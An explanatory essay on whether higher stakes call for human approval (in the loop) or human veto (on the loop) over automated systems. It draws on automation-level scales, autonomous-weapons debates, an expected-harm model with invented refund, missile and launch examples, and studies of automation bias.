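# Human in the loop or human on the loop: do higher stakes require tighter human control of automated systems?

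## What do "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean, and what is the dispute about?

"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe two ways of sharing control between a person and an automated system. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves or contributes to the decision. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default, and a person can stop, change or override it. The phrases come from engineering and military planning, and people who write about hospitals, banks, cars and artificial intelligence (AI) now use them too.

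Once a shop's refund software has found a customer's forty-dollar claim valid, it can either wait for a clerk to click a button before it sends the money, or send the money after an hour unless the clerk cancels. A missile-defence battery that protects a town from rockets can also run both ways. After its radar picks up an object and its computer plots where the object will land, the battery either fires only when an officer gives the command, or fires unless the officer presses a stop key in the few seconds available. The click and the command are approvals, which a person must give before an action takes effect. The cancellation and the stop key are vetoes, which halt an action that would otherwise go ahead.

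When the human does not respond, requiring approval leads to missed actions, while allowing a veto leads to wrong ones. A missed action is a needed one that never came or came too late, and a wrong action is one the system should not have taken. If the clerk has gone to lunch, the approval version pays no refunds, while the veto version pays all of them, including the fraudulent ones. If the officer freezes, the battery that needs approval lets the rocket land, while the battery that allows a veto fires at whatever the radar has found, which may be a friendly aircraft.

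How much either error matters depends on a few other things. The time budget is the time between the moment someone can first make a decision and the moment it no longer helps. It is days for the refund and seconds for the rocket. Reversibility is how far people can undo the harm of a wrong action, and how much effort or money that takes. Visibility is how soon, and by whom, an error gets noticed. Some machines also have a safe state, in which they can stay while people work out what to do. A reactor, for example, can be shut down. A battery under fire has no safe state, because people may die if it doesn't shoot.

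### Ten levels of automation

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before AI made that division a public question. In 1951 Paul Fitts published a list of what each does better. The list, reprinted in the engineer Thomas Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, puts "exercising judgment" in the human column and "responding quickly to control signals" in the machine column. A missile battery needs both at once, so the list does not settle who should control it.

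Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation to counter the tendency at the time to talk as if a system was either automated or not. The two engineers were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, which no computer of the time could run alone. Most readers know the scale in a shorter form that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, and which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduce in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The table below paraphrases this shorter form, and its right-hand column shows what each level leaves to the person.

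| Level | The computer | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gives no help | decides and acts alone |
| 2 | lists all the options | chooses |
| 3 | cuts the list to a few | chooses from the shortlist |
| 4 | suggests one option | takes it or does something else |
| 5 | carries out its suggestion if the person approves | approves or refuses |
| 6 | acts after a limited time unless the person vetoes | vetoes in time or lets it run |
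| 7 | acts, then always informs the person | learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | acts, and informs the person only on request | can ask afterwards |
| 9 | acts, and informs the person only if it selects to | may never hear of it |
| 10 | acts and ignores the person | has no part |

Each step down the table gives the computer a little more to do, but the step from level 5 to level 6 also changes the person's role. At level 5 every action depends on a person's approval, whereas at level 6 the computer acts unless a person stops it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call approval a "gate" and the veto window a "switch", and complain that the scale treats this change as just another increment. The distinction does not depend on how much time the person has. A clerk with a week to cancel a refund still has only a veto, because the money goes out if the clerk does nothing, while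 an officer who takes half a second to give a command is still giving approval.

The usefulness of a veto depends on how much time the person has to use it, and the scale's wording on this has changed. Johnson and colleagues show that at level 6 in the 1978 table, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". By 2000, the same level gave the person "a restricted time to veto". Johnson and colleagues also point out that the 1978 wording implies that someone is watching the machine work and has a way to stop it, yet the accompanying list of human and computer functions doesn't include "stop".

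They also object, more broadly, that later writers applied the original table to whole systems, when it covered "a single elemental decisive step". A missile battery searches the sky, tracks an object, identifies it, picks an interceptor and fires, and each of these steps can be at a different level. Sheridan remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than he expected, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* makes clear that the 1978 scale was never guidance for designers. The scale describes who does what at one step, but doesn't specify which level that step should have.

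### A gate and a switch

Baum and Laux base their own definitions on a person's causal role in the decision process rather than on levels. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default, but the person could intervene to prevent, modify or override an output, or the process itself.

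The test gives clear answers in awkward cases. A mandatory sign-off is still a gate even if the signer never reads what they are signing, because nothing happens without the signature. Someone who watches a self-running process and rightly leaves it alone has caused nothing, but Baum and Laux think the watching still serves a purpose because the watcher would have stopped a bad output.

On-the-loop control comes in three timings:

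- **During operation.** A supervisor watches refunds as they come up and cancels a suspicious one. Baum and Laux call this synchronous control. It covers even a refund that the shop holds overnight for checking, because the supervisor can still act before the money moves.
- **By later review.** The supervisor reads last week's refunds, finds a pattern of fraud and tightens the rules. This asynchronous control comes too late for last week's money and improves next week's decisions.
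- **By limits set in advance.** Before the software runs, the supervisor forbids automatic refunds above fifty dollars. This is anticipatory control, and the question it puts to people is whether they have drawn the bounds of permissible decisions tightly enough.

Only control during operation can stop a particular decision from going wrong as it is being made. Baum and Laux count limits as anticipatory control only if people can inspect how they work in use and revise them. They treat a choice that nobody can revisit as merely design. Design-stage control is a looser term for both, and covers any judgment people make beforehand when they set a system's limits, thresholds and permitted uses.

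One machine can combine several of these arrangements. Baum and Laux imagine a self-driving car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for routing. It also brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct. If the driver can adjust how sensitive the braking is, the driver controls it through limits set in advance. Whether such a car "has a human in the loop" therefore depends on which decision is meant.

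Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify these systems differently, by how far the person can shape the result. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, a program that can pause to consult an outside source, which here is a person. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only halt the program. The program computes a total function, meaning that each input has one fixed answer, which the person cannot change. In "endpoint action", the program asks the person one question and gives the reply as its output. In "involved interaction", it can ask repeated questions, with no limit set beforehand. Their example is a route planner. In trivial monitoring, it offers the driver one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action, it offers a choice between the fastest route and the most economical. In involved interaction, the driver may say they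 want to visit a sibling, and the planner asks about dates and luggage and perhaps ends by suggesting the train.

Chiodo and colleagues equate trivial monitoring with a human on the loop who can only stop the process. But by Baum and Laux's test, a driver who must accept the only route offered before anything happens is in the loop. The two schemes differ here because a person who can only approve and a person who can only veto have the same two options, to let the system proceed or to stop it. The difference matters only when the person does nothing, since the system then waits for approval but proceeds without a veto. Someone who can also rewrite the proposal before approving it has more control than someone who can only approve or only veto.

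A person on the loop may therefore oversee a system better than a person in it. A clerk who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day without reading is in the loop but oversees nothing, while a well-prepared monitor with time to act may catch many problems. Baum and Laux make this point partly because some legal duties of oversight depend on it.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the term "loop" altogether. They trace it to an early diagram of Sheridan's, in which signals run from sensors to a controller and back out to motors, with a person joined to the circuit. A system that judges loan applications has no such circuit. Everyday speech adds to the confusion, since "keep me in the loop" means "keep me informed", and a level 7 machine does that after it has acted. Wilson and colleagues suspect that the vagueness benefits sellers, who can advertise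 a human in the loop without disclosing what the human does. Their warning about the slogan is fair, but it does less to weaken the underlying distinction, which is whether a system waits for a person before it acts.

### From drones to a campaign against "killer robots"

The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) referred to yet another loop, the OODA loop, in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. The planners expected technology to cut that cycle to micro- or nanoseconds by 2047. People would then increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions. The planners also hoped automation would cut the number of operators for transit flights by up to 40% in the near term.

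The US Air Force meant to keep people in control. They would be able to override a system "instantaneously" during a mission, and commanders would set its degree of autonomy by type of mission and sometimes by phase. But nobody can veto a decision made in nanoseconds, so an override could affect only later decisions or the mission as a whole. The planners left it to political and military leaders to decide whether machines should make lethal decisions at all, and who would answer for their mistakes.

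Three years later, the phrases entered a public campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quoted the Air Force's sentence and sorted robotic weapons into three groups. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons do so under the supervision of an operator who can override them. Out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input. The campaigners also counted on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous if their supervision was too limited to matter. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched the on-the-loop group to the US Defense Department's term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

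Weapons then in service show why weak human supervision worried the campaigners. Israel's Iron Dome detects a rocket and sends a recommendation to an operator. It needs the operator's command to fire, but the operator must decide at once. The American C-RAM, a rapid-firing gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, is harder to classify because accounts of it differ. A US Army publication described an operator certifying each target, which suggests approval. The writer Peter W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, described only a veto, with half a second to use it and few operators willing to challenge the machine. That reluctance is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to report, despite contrary evidence. The campaigners could not establish whether the operator monitoring Germany's Mantis gun had any power to override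 it.

### The rule that control should rise with the stakes

Many people conclude that the graver the possible harm, the greater the need for a person to approve each action. Human Rights Watch gave three reasons for requiring human control when the harm is death. Telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding human intentions, which the group thought no robot could do. Compassion can keep a soldier from killing. And if no person ordered the shot, it is unclear whom a court could hold responsible.

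Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, turn the rule into a procedure for AI systems in general. They write that the level of human oversight should be "proportionate to risk". An organisation rates how much the AI's output influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be, each as low, medium or high, and combines the two ratings in a grid.

At the highest risk, a "human in command" keeps primary authority and the AI only advises. A loan officer, for example, makes the final decision on a bank loan. At medium to medium-high risk, a person approves each output before anything happens, as when a counsellor reviews a prediction that a student will fail before acting on it. At low to medium risk, the system runs while people watch, as when clinic staff monitor software that books appointments. By Baum and Laux's test, the loan officer and the counsellor are both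 gates, so as risk rises the scheme moves from letting people veto what the system does to requiring their approval.

In this scheme, how bad a wrong decision is depends on how severe and how probable the harm would be, and on how easily someone could detect the error before it did damage. The scheme does not consider how much time there is to act. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review can cause delay in medical emergencies and other urgent cases, but they do not change the grid to account for it. This has an odd result for self-driving cars. They would let the car handle everyday navigation, but require human confirmation or full human authority for "safety-critical maneuvers such as collision avoidance". Taken literally, this means the car would wait for its driver's consent before swerving or braking. Baum and Laux use emergency braking as their example of an action too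 fast for a person to correct.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, disputes the rule itself in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He finds the intuition behind it understandable but "in important respects, wrong". He argues that human oversight can sometimes work as a backstop in traffic management, service delivery and even routine policing, because errors are visible, people can revisit decisions, and delay is tolerable. In a crisis, people must decide fast on incomplete information, and hesitation does more harm. In combat, their decisions are often irreversible too. Human checks on single decisions would therefore be weakest where the rule most requires them. Santoro would focus mainly on control at the design stage instead.

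Santoro's criticism applies to human vetoes as well as human approval. He uses "approval" and "override" almost interchangeably, and his doubts about a stressed operator with no more information than the machine apply as much to stopping a shot as to ordering one. He does want operators to watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong. But if he is right, there is no reason to think that replacing approval with a veto over each shot would help much.

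He also makes factual claims in drawing this contrast, and he supports them with reasoning and a hypothetical case, a white van that may or may not carry explosives, rather than with measurements. Errors in routine services may be less visible or harder to undo than he supposes, and people under pressure may do better or worse than he fears. His two settings differ in both stakes and speed, so it is hard to know which difference causes the problem. If approval fails in combat because there are only seconds to decide, we can infer little about a judge, who faces grave stakes but has hours or days to weigh a computer's risk score before passing sentence.

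Santoro's argument also has a logical gap, because it is about how reliable a human check is, while the rule he attacks is about how much the check matters. A reviewer who catches one error in ten may be worth having if each error would kill hundreds of people and waiting does no harm, but does more harm than good if rockets land while the battery waits for the review. Which side is right about a given system depends on how often the person would stop a wrong action, how much harm that would prevent, and how much harm the waiting would do.

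## When does waiting for a person's approval reduce expected harm?

A simple model can compare these quantities. A machine proposes an action, such as paying a refund or firing an interceptor, and the proposal is wrong with probability *e*. Carrying out a wrong proposal does harm *C*, failing to carry out a right one does harm *M*, and carrying out a right one late does harm *d*. The three harms can be measured in any common unit, such as dollars or lives. Expected harm is the average harm per proposal, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

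With no human involved, the machine carries out every proposal at once, and only the wrong ones do harm:

Automatic: *eC*

Now put a person in the loop. The approver rejects a wrong proposal with probability *h* and a right one with probability *f*. Wrong proposals that get past the approver still do harm *C*. Right proposals that the approver rejects become missed actions, and the ones the approver accepts happen late:

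Approval: *e*(1 − *h*)*C* + (1 − *e*)(*fM* + (1 − *f*)*d*)

An approver who stays silent until the time budget runs out has in effect rejected the proposal, so silence raises both *h* and *f*.

A person on the loop instead vetoes wrong actions at rate *v* and right ones at rate *g*:

Veto: *e*(1 − *v*)*C* + (1 − *e*)*gM*

Here the machine goes ahead if the person doesn't respond, so silence lowers both rates. The formula has no delay term because the machine doesn't wait. If a shop holds each refund for an hour so that a clerk can cancel it, the delay does some harm that the formula leaves out. The formula also leaves out the power to change an action rather than stop it, which Baum and Laux include in their definition of a human on the loop.

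Approval does less harm than full automation when

*ehC* > (1 − *e*)(*fM* + (1 − *f*)*d*)

Waiting for a person's approval reduces expected harm when the harm the approver prevents by catching wrong proposals is greater than the harm they cause by blocking or delaying right ones. If 5% of proposals are wrong, nineteen right proposals have to wait for every wrong one. Even an approver who never makes a mistake then reduces expected harm only if each delay does less than a nineteenth of the harm of a wrong action.

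### Three worked cases

The numbers below are invented to show how the arithmetic behaves. In each case 5% of the machine's proposals are wrong.

| | Refund | Missile defence | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of a wrong action, *C* | 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Harm of a missed action, *M* | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harm of a delayed right action, *d* | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Approver rejects wrong / right proposals, *h* / *f* | 60% / 5% | 20% / 10% | 90% / 10% |
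| Monitor vetoes wrong / right actions, *v* / *g* | 20% / 1% | 10% / 2% | 50% / 5% |
| Expected harm, automatic | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50,000 |
| Expected harm, approval | 3.85 | 30.6 | 5,181 |
| Expected harm, veto | 4.19 | 6.4 | 25,048 |

For refunds, approval has the lowest expected harm, but only by a small margin. The clerk's checks cut the harm from wrong payments from 5 to 2, but add 1.85 by refusing some honest customers and keeping the rest waiting. If the harm from a delay were 1.4 rather than 1, the veto would be better. If it were above about 2.3, the shop would do better to pay every claim without review.

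The refund result also depends on the assumption that the clerk catches 60% of wrong refunds when a click is compulsory but 20% when cancelling is optional. If the clerk read every claim with the same care either way, rejecting 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, the veto would reduce harm to 2.95, less than under approval. Approval does better here because the example assumes it makes people look, which experiments would need to test.

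A catch rate like 60% also combines two steps, noticing an error and correcting it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food benefits, varies these steps separately. When staff reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, raising their success at correcting real errors from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that reached the target from 17 to 21. Raising the AI's detection rate by the same amount had the same effect. Failed corrections still took up reviewers' time.

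In the missile case, approval multiplies expected harm by six, mainly because of the delay rather than the officer's low catch rate. Even an officer who caught every wrong shot and never blocked a right one would leave expected harm at 19, because every needed interception would come late. Each delay does harm of 20, equivalent to letting one rocket in five through. Right shots outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one, and a missed rocket is as bad as a wrong shot, so the delays do more harm than catching every wrong shot would prevent.

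Here too, the veto does slightly worse than automation. The officer prevents 0.5 units of harm by stopping wrong shots but causes 1.9 by stopping right ones. To match automation, the officer would have to catch 38% of the wrong shots instead of 10%, or stop fewer than one right shot in 190.

The result in the launch case depends almost entirely on how much worse a wrong launch is than a missed one. Here it does a thousand times the harm, so an approver who caught just one wrong launch in 270 would be worth the wait. Approval does less harm than the veto because the approver catches 90% of wrong launches and the monitor only 50%. If failing to launch were as bad as launching by mistake, with both harms set at a million, approval would do about twice the harm of automatic launching. Two people can therefore agree about how reliable officers are and still disagree about approval because they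 disagree about how bad it is not to act. Real launch decisions involve more people and more stages than this example.

### Multiplying the stakes

If every harm in a case becomes *k* times as large, all three totals become *k* times as large and their order stays the same, so greater severity alone never turns a harmful approval step into a useful one. If the refunds matter ten times as much, the totals are 50, 38.5 and 41.9, and approval still has the lowest. If the missile attack is a thousand times as deadly, they are 5,000, 30,600 and 6,400, and approval still has the highest.

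*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) works out when to offer a donated kidney in the standard order and when to route it out of sequence. If wrongly keeping a kidney in the standard order counts as a loss of 1 and wrongly taking it out counts as a loss of β, the best rule is to keep it there whenever the probability that it belongs there is at least 1/(1 + β). If β is one half, the threshold is two thirds. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so it would be the same for a life-and-death decision as for routing parcels if the ratio were the same.

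One good reason to think stakes matter is that a reviewer's time costs about the same whatever is under review, so higher stakes can justify paying for a check that already reduces harm. If each review costs the shop 2 units, approval of refunds isn't worth the money, because it prevents only 1.15 units of harm. If all the harms double, it prevents 2.3 units and becomes worth paying for. In the missile case, however, approval adds 25.6 units of harm, so stakes ten times as high mean 256 units of extra harm, plus the cost of the reviews.

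The popular rule that higher stakes require tighter human control follows if reviews always work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model of when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, should stop for approval. In its simplest version, the organisation reviews every action if the expected harm of an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise reviews none. The only cost of a reviewed action is the review itself, which amounts to assuming that the reviewer catches every error, blocks no good actions and causes no harmful delay. With such a reviewer, requiring approval is always the better choice once the stakes are high enough.

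The result changes when reviewers can make mistakes, as a model in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows. Yu, Liu and Zhang study software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. Their main scenario assigns a loss of 100 to a missed hot day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If reviewers never err, checking a "safe" prediction reduces expected loss when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1%, and checking a "hot" prediction does so when that chance exceeds 33%.

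If a reviewer is right 90% of the time, their formula gives a slightly higher threshold for checking a "safe" prediction, about 1.4%. No "hot" prediction is worth checking, because the reviewer might cancel a real alarm, and a missed alarm does far more harm than a false one. This holds even if both kinds of error are a thousand times as harmful. The burden of the review becomes almost negligible by comparison, but the reviewer's mistakes would still be expected to do more harm than the review prevents.

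Reviewing more can also cost too much. In Yu and colleagues' test, a policy that sent 75% of days to review caught 93% of the software's errors and cost 1.24 a day. Automatic decisions, with the alarm threshold set to suit the costs, cost 0.60 a day. The lowest cost, 0.42 a day, came from a policy that sent a person only the software's least confident predictions, which covered 31% of days.

People who say that higher stakes call for approval are often thinking of cases where a wrong action is terrible and waiting is merely annoying, rather than cases where everything is multiplied. Raising *C* while *M* and *d* stay the same does favour approval, as the launch case shows. Using the word "stakes" for both changes is misleading, because in an emergency the harm of doing nothing usually rises as well.

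### What reversibility changes

Reversibility can change *C* by itself, because *C* counts only the harm that people cannot undo, plus the cost of undoing the rest. Suppose the shop finds a way to recover money from fraudulent claimants, which cuts the net harm of a wrong refund from 100 to 50. Automatic payment now does 2.5 units of harm, approval 2.85 and the veto 2.19. Approval has gone from the best option to the worst, although the clerk is no less skilled. This holds only if someone notices the fraud, because otherwise the shop cannot recover the money.

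Designers of AI agents use a cruder version of this idea. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, "always warrant approval", while reversible ones, such as searching the web, generally do not. This is sensible for a program that runs errands, because an email can nearly always wait, but it would be bad advice for the missile battery. Firing is irreversible, but so is letting the rocket land, and a rule based only on whether the action can be undone leaves out the harm of waiting. Designers need to consider both whether people can undo a wrong action and whether they can make up for a missed one.

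### Earlier analyses, and the pilot's two seconds

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses the rates at which each misses real failures and raises false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. Their basic comparison gives the job to either the person or the machine, so it doesn't directly describe an approver, who reviews what the machine has already proposed. If the machine fails to detect a rocket, it makes no proposal, and the person has nothing to approve or veto.

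The prior probability of a real failure matters because *e* is the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong, not the machine's error rate. Suppose an alarm never misses a real failure and goes off falsely in only 1% of checks. If real failures turn up once in ten thousand checks, there will be about a hundred false alarms for each real one, and *e* will be 99%. An approver who reviews those alarms is therefore much more useful than the 1% suggests. When a danger is very rare, this can be a reason to require approval even with an accurate machine, provided the approver has time to look.

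Sheridan and Parasuraman considered how accurate decisions are, but not how fast. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, took time into account in his analysis of what should happen when an aircraft's engine seems to fail during the take-off run. Inagaki (2003) explains in *Adaptive Automation* that the standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, known as V1, and otherwise to take off and make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping and start to pull back the throttles. Inagaki notes that every year there were reports of pilots needlessly rejecting take-offs and running off the runway.

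In the probability model, the engine sensor can give false alerts. The pilot can misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure, or hesitate without deciding. The harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the situation. Inagaki compares the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer does.

The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when it is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. In between, it depends on the circumstances. Control should pass from the pilot to the computer because the situation allows less hesitation as the aircraft gains speed. In the terms used here, *d* rises towards *M*. The number of lives at risk cannot explain this handover, because the same people are on board throughout the run.

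Inagaki also looked for a way to leave the pilot in charge throughout, and found that this would require changing the cockpit display. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. A display that showed "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step. In experiments, Inagaki and two colleagues found that better displays helped too little, and that decisions were more accurate when authority could shift between pilot and computer.

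A later paper, *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012), applies similar reasoning to a car whose driver hasn't reacted to sudden braking ahead. It compares a computer that brakes by itself with one that sounds a warning and leaves the braking to the driver. Both computers have to recognise the danger and detect that the driver isn't braking. The warning works only if the driver also responds properly and in time, so automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents.

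Automatic braking can also cause harm. The two computers misjudge a safe road equally often, but a needless warning only irritates the driver, while needless emergency braking may cause a crash from behind. The computer could make fewer such mistakes by waiting for more data, but with a warning system, that wait leaves the driver less time to react. The number of wrong proposals and the harm of delay are therefore not really separate inputs, since reducing one can increase the other.

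The fastest arrangement is not always best. Inagaki describes a simulated emergency at a nuclear power plant, a burst tube in a steam generator, in which the automation either waited for the operator's approval, allowed a limited time for a veto, or acted and then informed the operator. The veto arrangement finished the task soonest on average, but acting and then informing put the least mental load on the operator, so a designer who cared about both speed and mental load would have to choose between them.

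### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The result about multiplying the stakes holds only if people perform equally well when more is at risk, and no formula can establish whether they do. A clerk may check a million-dollar transfer more carefully than a forty-dollar refund, which raises *h*, but may also take longer and refuse more good transfers, which raises *d* and *f*. In the Modern War Institute article, Santoro expects people to do worse under pressure, in which case *h* would fall when *C* is greatest.

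How people take part may matter as much as the pressure they are under. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the arrangements that rely most on human input have the greatest potential for safety, partly because someone who answers questions throughout the process has more chances to notice a problem before the final output. In the model, those extra chances would raise *h*, possibly by a lot. But each question takes time, so the argument is much stronger for planning a journey than for stopping a rocket.

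The approver may also make the same mistakes as the machine. The rate *h* should measure how often the approver catches the errors that this particular machine makes. An officer who looks at the same misleading radar picture as the computer may miss exactly those errors, despite doing well on a test with other errors. *Systems with Human Monitors* treats the person and the automated alarm as two noisy channels whose errors partly coincide, and shows that the best setting for the alarm alone is not the best setting for the pair. A designer who tunes the machine first and adds an approver afterwards may therefore choose a setting that is not the best for the pair.

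The benefit of adding a second approver also depends on whether the two approvers make the same mistakes. In the launch case, suppose two officers must both agree, and each is as good as the single approver was. If their mistakes are independent, the share of wrong launches that get through falls from 10% to 1%, and expected harm drops from 5,181 to about 757, even though the pair blocks 19% of right launches. If they always make the same mistakes, expected harm stays at 5,181.

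Evidence on how far judges share mistakes comes from AI systems. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that had to approve or reject items such as computer code and factual claims. The models often erred on the same items. For judges who are right 80% of the time, Li and Hai calculate that even an unlimited panel deciding by majority would keep between 21% and 90% of a single judge's error, given the range of correlations they measured between models from different families. Human officers differ from language models, but two officers may share a screen, a training course and a commander, so multiplying their error rates together probably underestimates the chance that both are wrong.

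The model also treats each proposal as a separate event. In practice, an unnoticed error can carry over into the next action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes this effect, which makes some review worthwhile even when the harm of a single action is less than the cost of checking it. In its example, the harm is a third of the review cost, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

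The hardest objection is to using expected harm as the measure. Averages make sense for a shop that pays thousands of refunds, because gains on some offset losses on others, but the losses from a nuclear war can't be offset this way. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss decision criteria other than expected value, and Chiodo and colleagues set average performance aside in favour of preventing harm. One could also give large harms extra weight by squaring every harm before taking the average. This doesn't change the order of the options in any of the three cases, and approval remains the worst choice for missile defence.

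The absolute size of the harm does matter if an authority sets a fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe, because it determines which outcomes the limit covers. Even with approval, one proposal in 200 leads to a wrong launch. An authority that would accept no more than one in a million would have to reject all three arrangements, and either require a machine that makes far fewer wrong proposals or stop using a machine to propose launches.

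## How well do approvers and monitors catch a machine's mistakes?

The results of the three worked cases depended on invented catch rates. The refund clerk has to stop about 37% of wrong refunds before approval does less harm than paying every claim immediately. In the launch case, approval is worth the delay even if the officer catches a much smaller share of errors. Psychologists and engineers have been measuring how often people catch a machine's errors for decades. Most of their subjects were students and pilots in simulators, though newer work covers doctors, recruiters and social workers.

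### Approvers who follow wrong advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, press a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and press another when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

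The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. Skitka gives the results in *Automation*, a report on the research for NASA. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one of them followed no wrong instructions.

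The students in this simulator were approvers, because nothing happened until they pressed a button. They rejected about 35% of wrong proposals. At that rate, approval in the refund case does 5.1 units of harm, slightly more than the 5.0 from paying every claim automatically. In the launch case, approval would still do less harm than automation. The missed events are a separate problem, because only a student who was still reading the gauges could respond to them.

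The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid alone was right on 88, so the students using it added almost nothing. They underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were, so blind faith doesn't explain why they added so little. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

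Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which the cockpit display announced an engine fire that the other instruments did not confirm. Virtually all of the professional pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in their simulator also tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared. Approvers may therefore sincerely but wrongly report that they checked a machine's output.

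Mary Cummings, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the same weakness on a task closer to the missile case. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight, and wanted to know how much the computer should help choose which missile to send to a new target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students a printed grid of missiles and targets, with the time left to redirect each missile. Every student solved one problem with the computer's ranking of the missiles and one without. For half the students, a spoken briefing included intelligence that the ranking could not include and that made its first choice wrong.

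The students decided faster with the ranking, whether or not it was right. It did not make them significantly more accurate overall, and they gave more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong. This is discouraging for approval, because people are supposed to catch errors like this one, where they have a relevant fact that the computer lacks. Cummings and Guerlain responded by removing the ranking from the next prototype. The computer would still find which missiles could reach the target, which is tedious for a person with up to 128 of them in the air, but the operator would choose among them unaided. The study was small and used paper instead of a live display, with only two problems per person, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

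Expertise and high stakes do not eliminate automation bias. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell the least, but even they got most of these cases wrong. The radiologists were not under the time pressure an officer faces when a rocket is incoming, so time pressure can't fully explain automation bias.

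### When people improve on the machine, and when they spoil it

The result of a single experiment can depend on the task it used. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) to compare tests with different scales. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

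In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the person was in the loop. Comparing these systems with the AI alone is therefore close to comparing human approval with full automation. The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better, but performed worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

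Two tasks from one of the pooled experiments show the pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time by themselves and 69% with the AI's help, which was still four percentage points worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time by themselves and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

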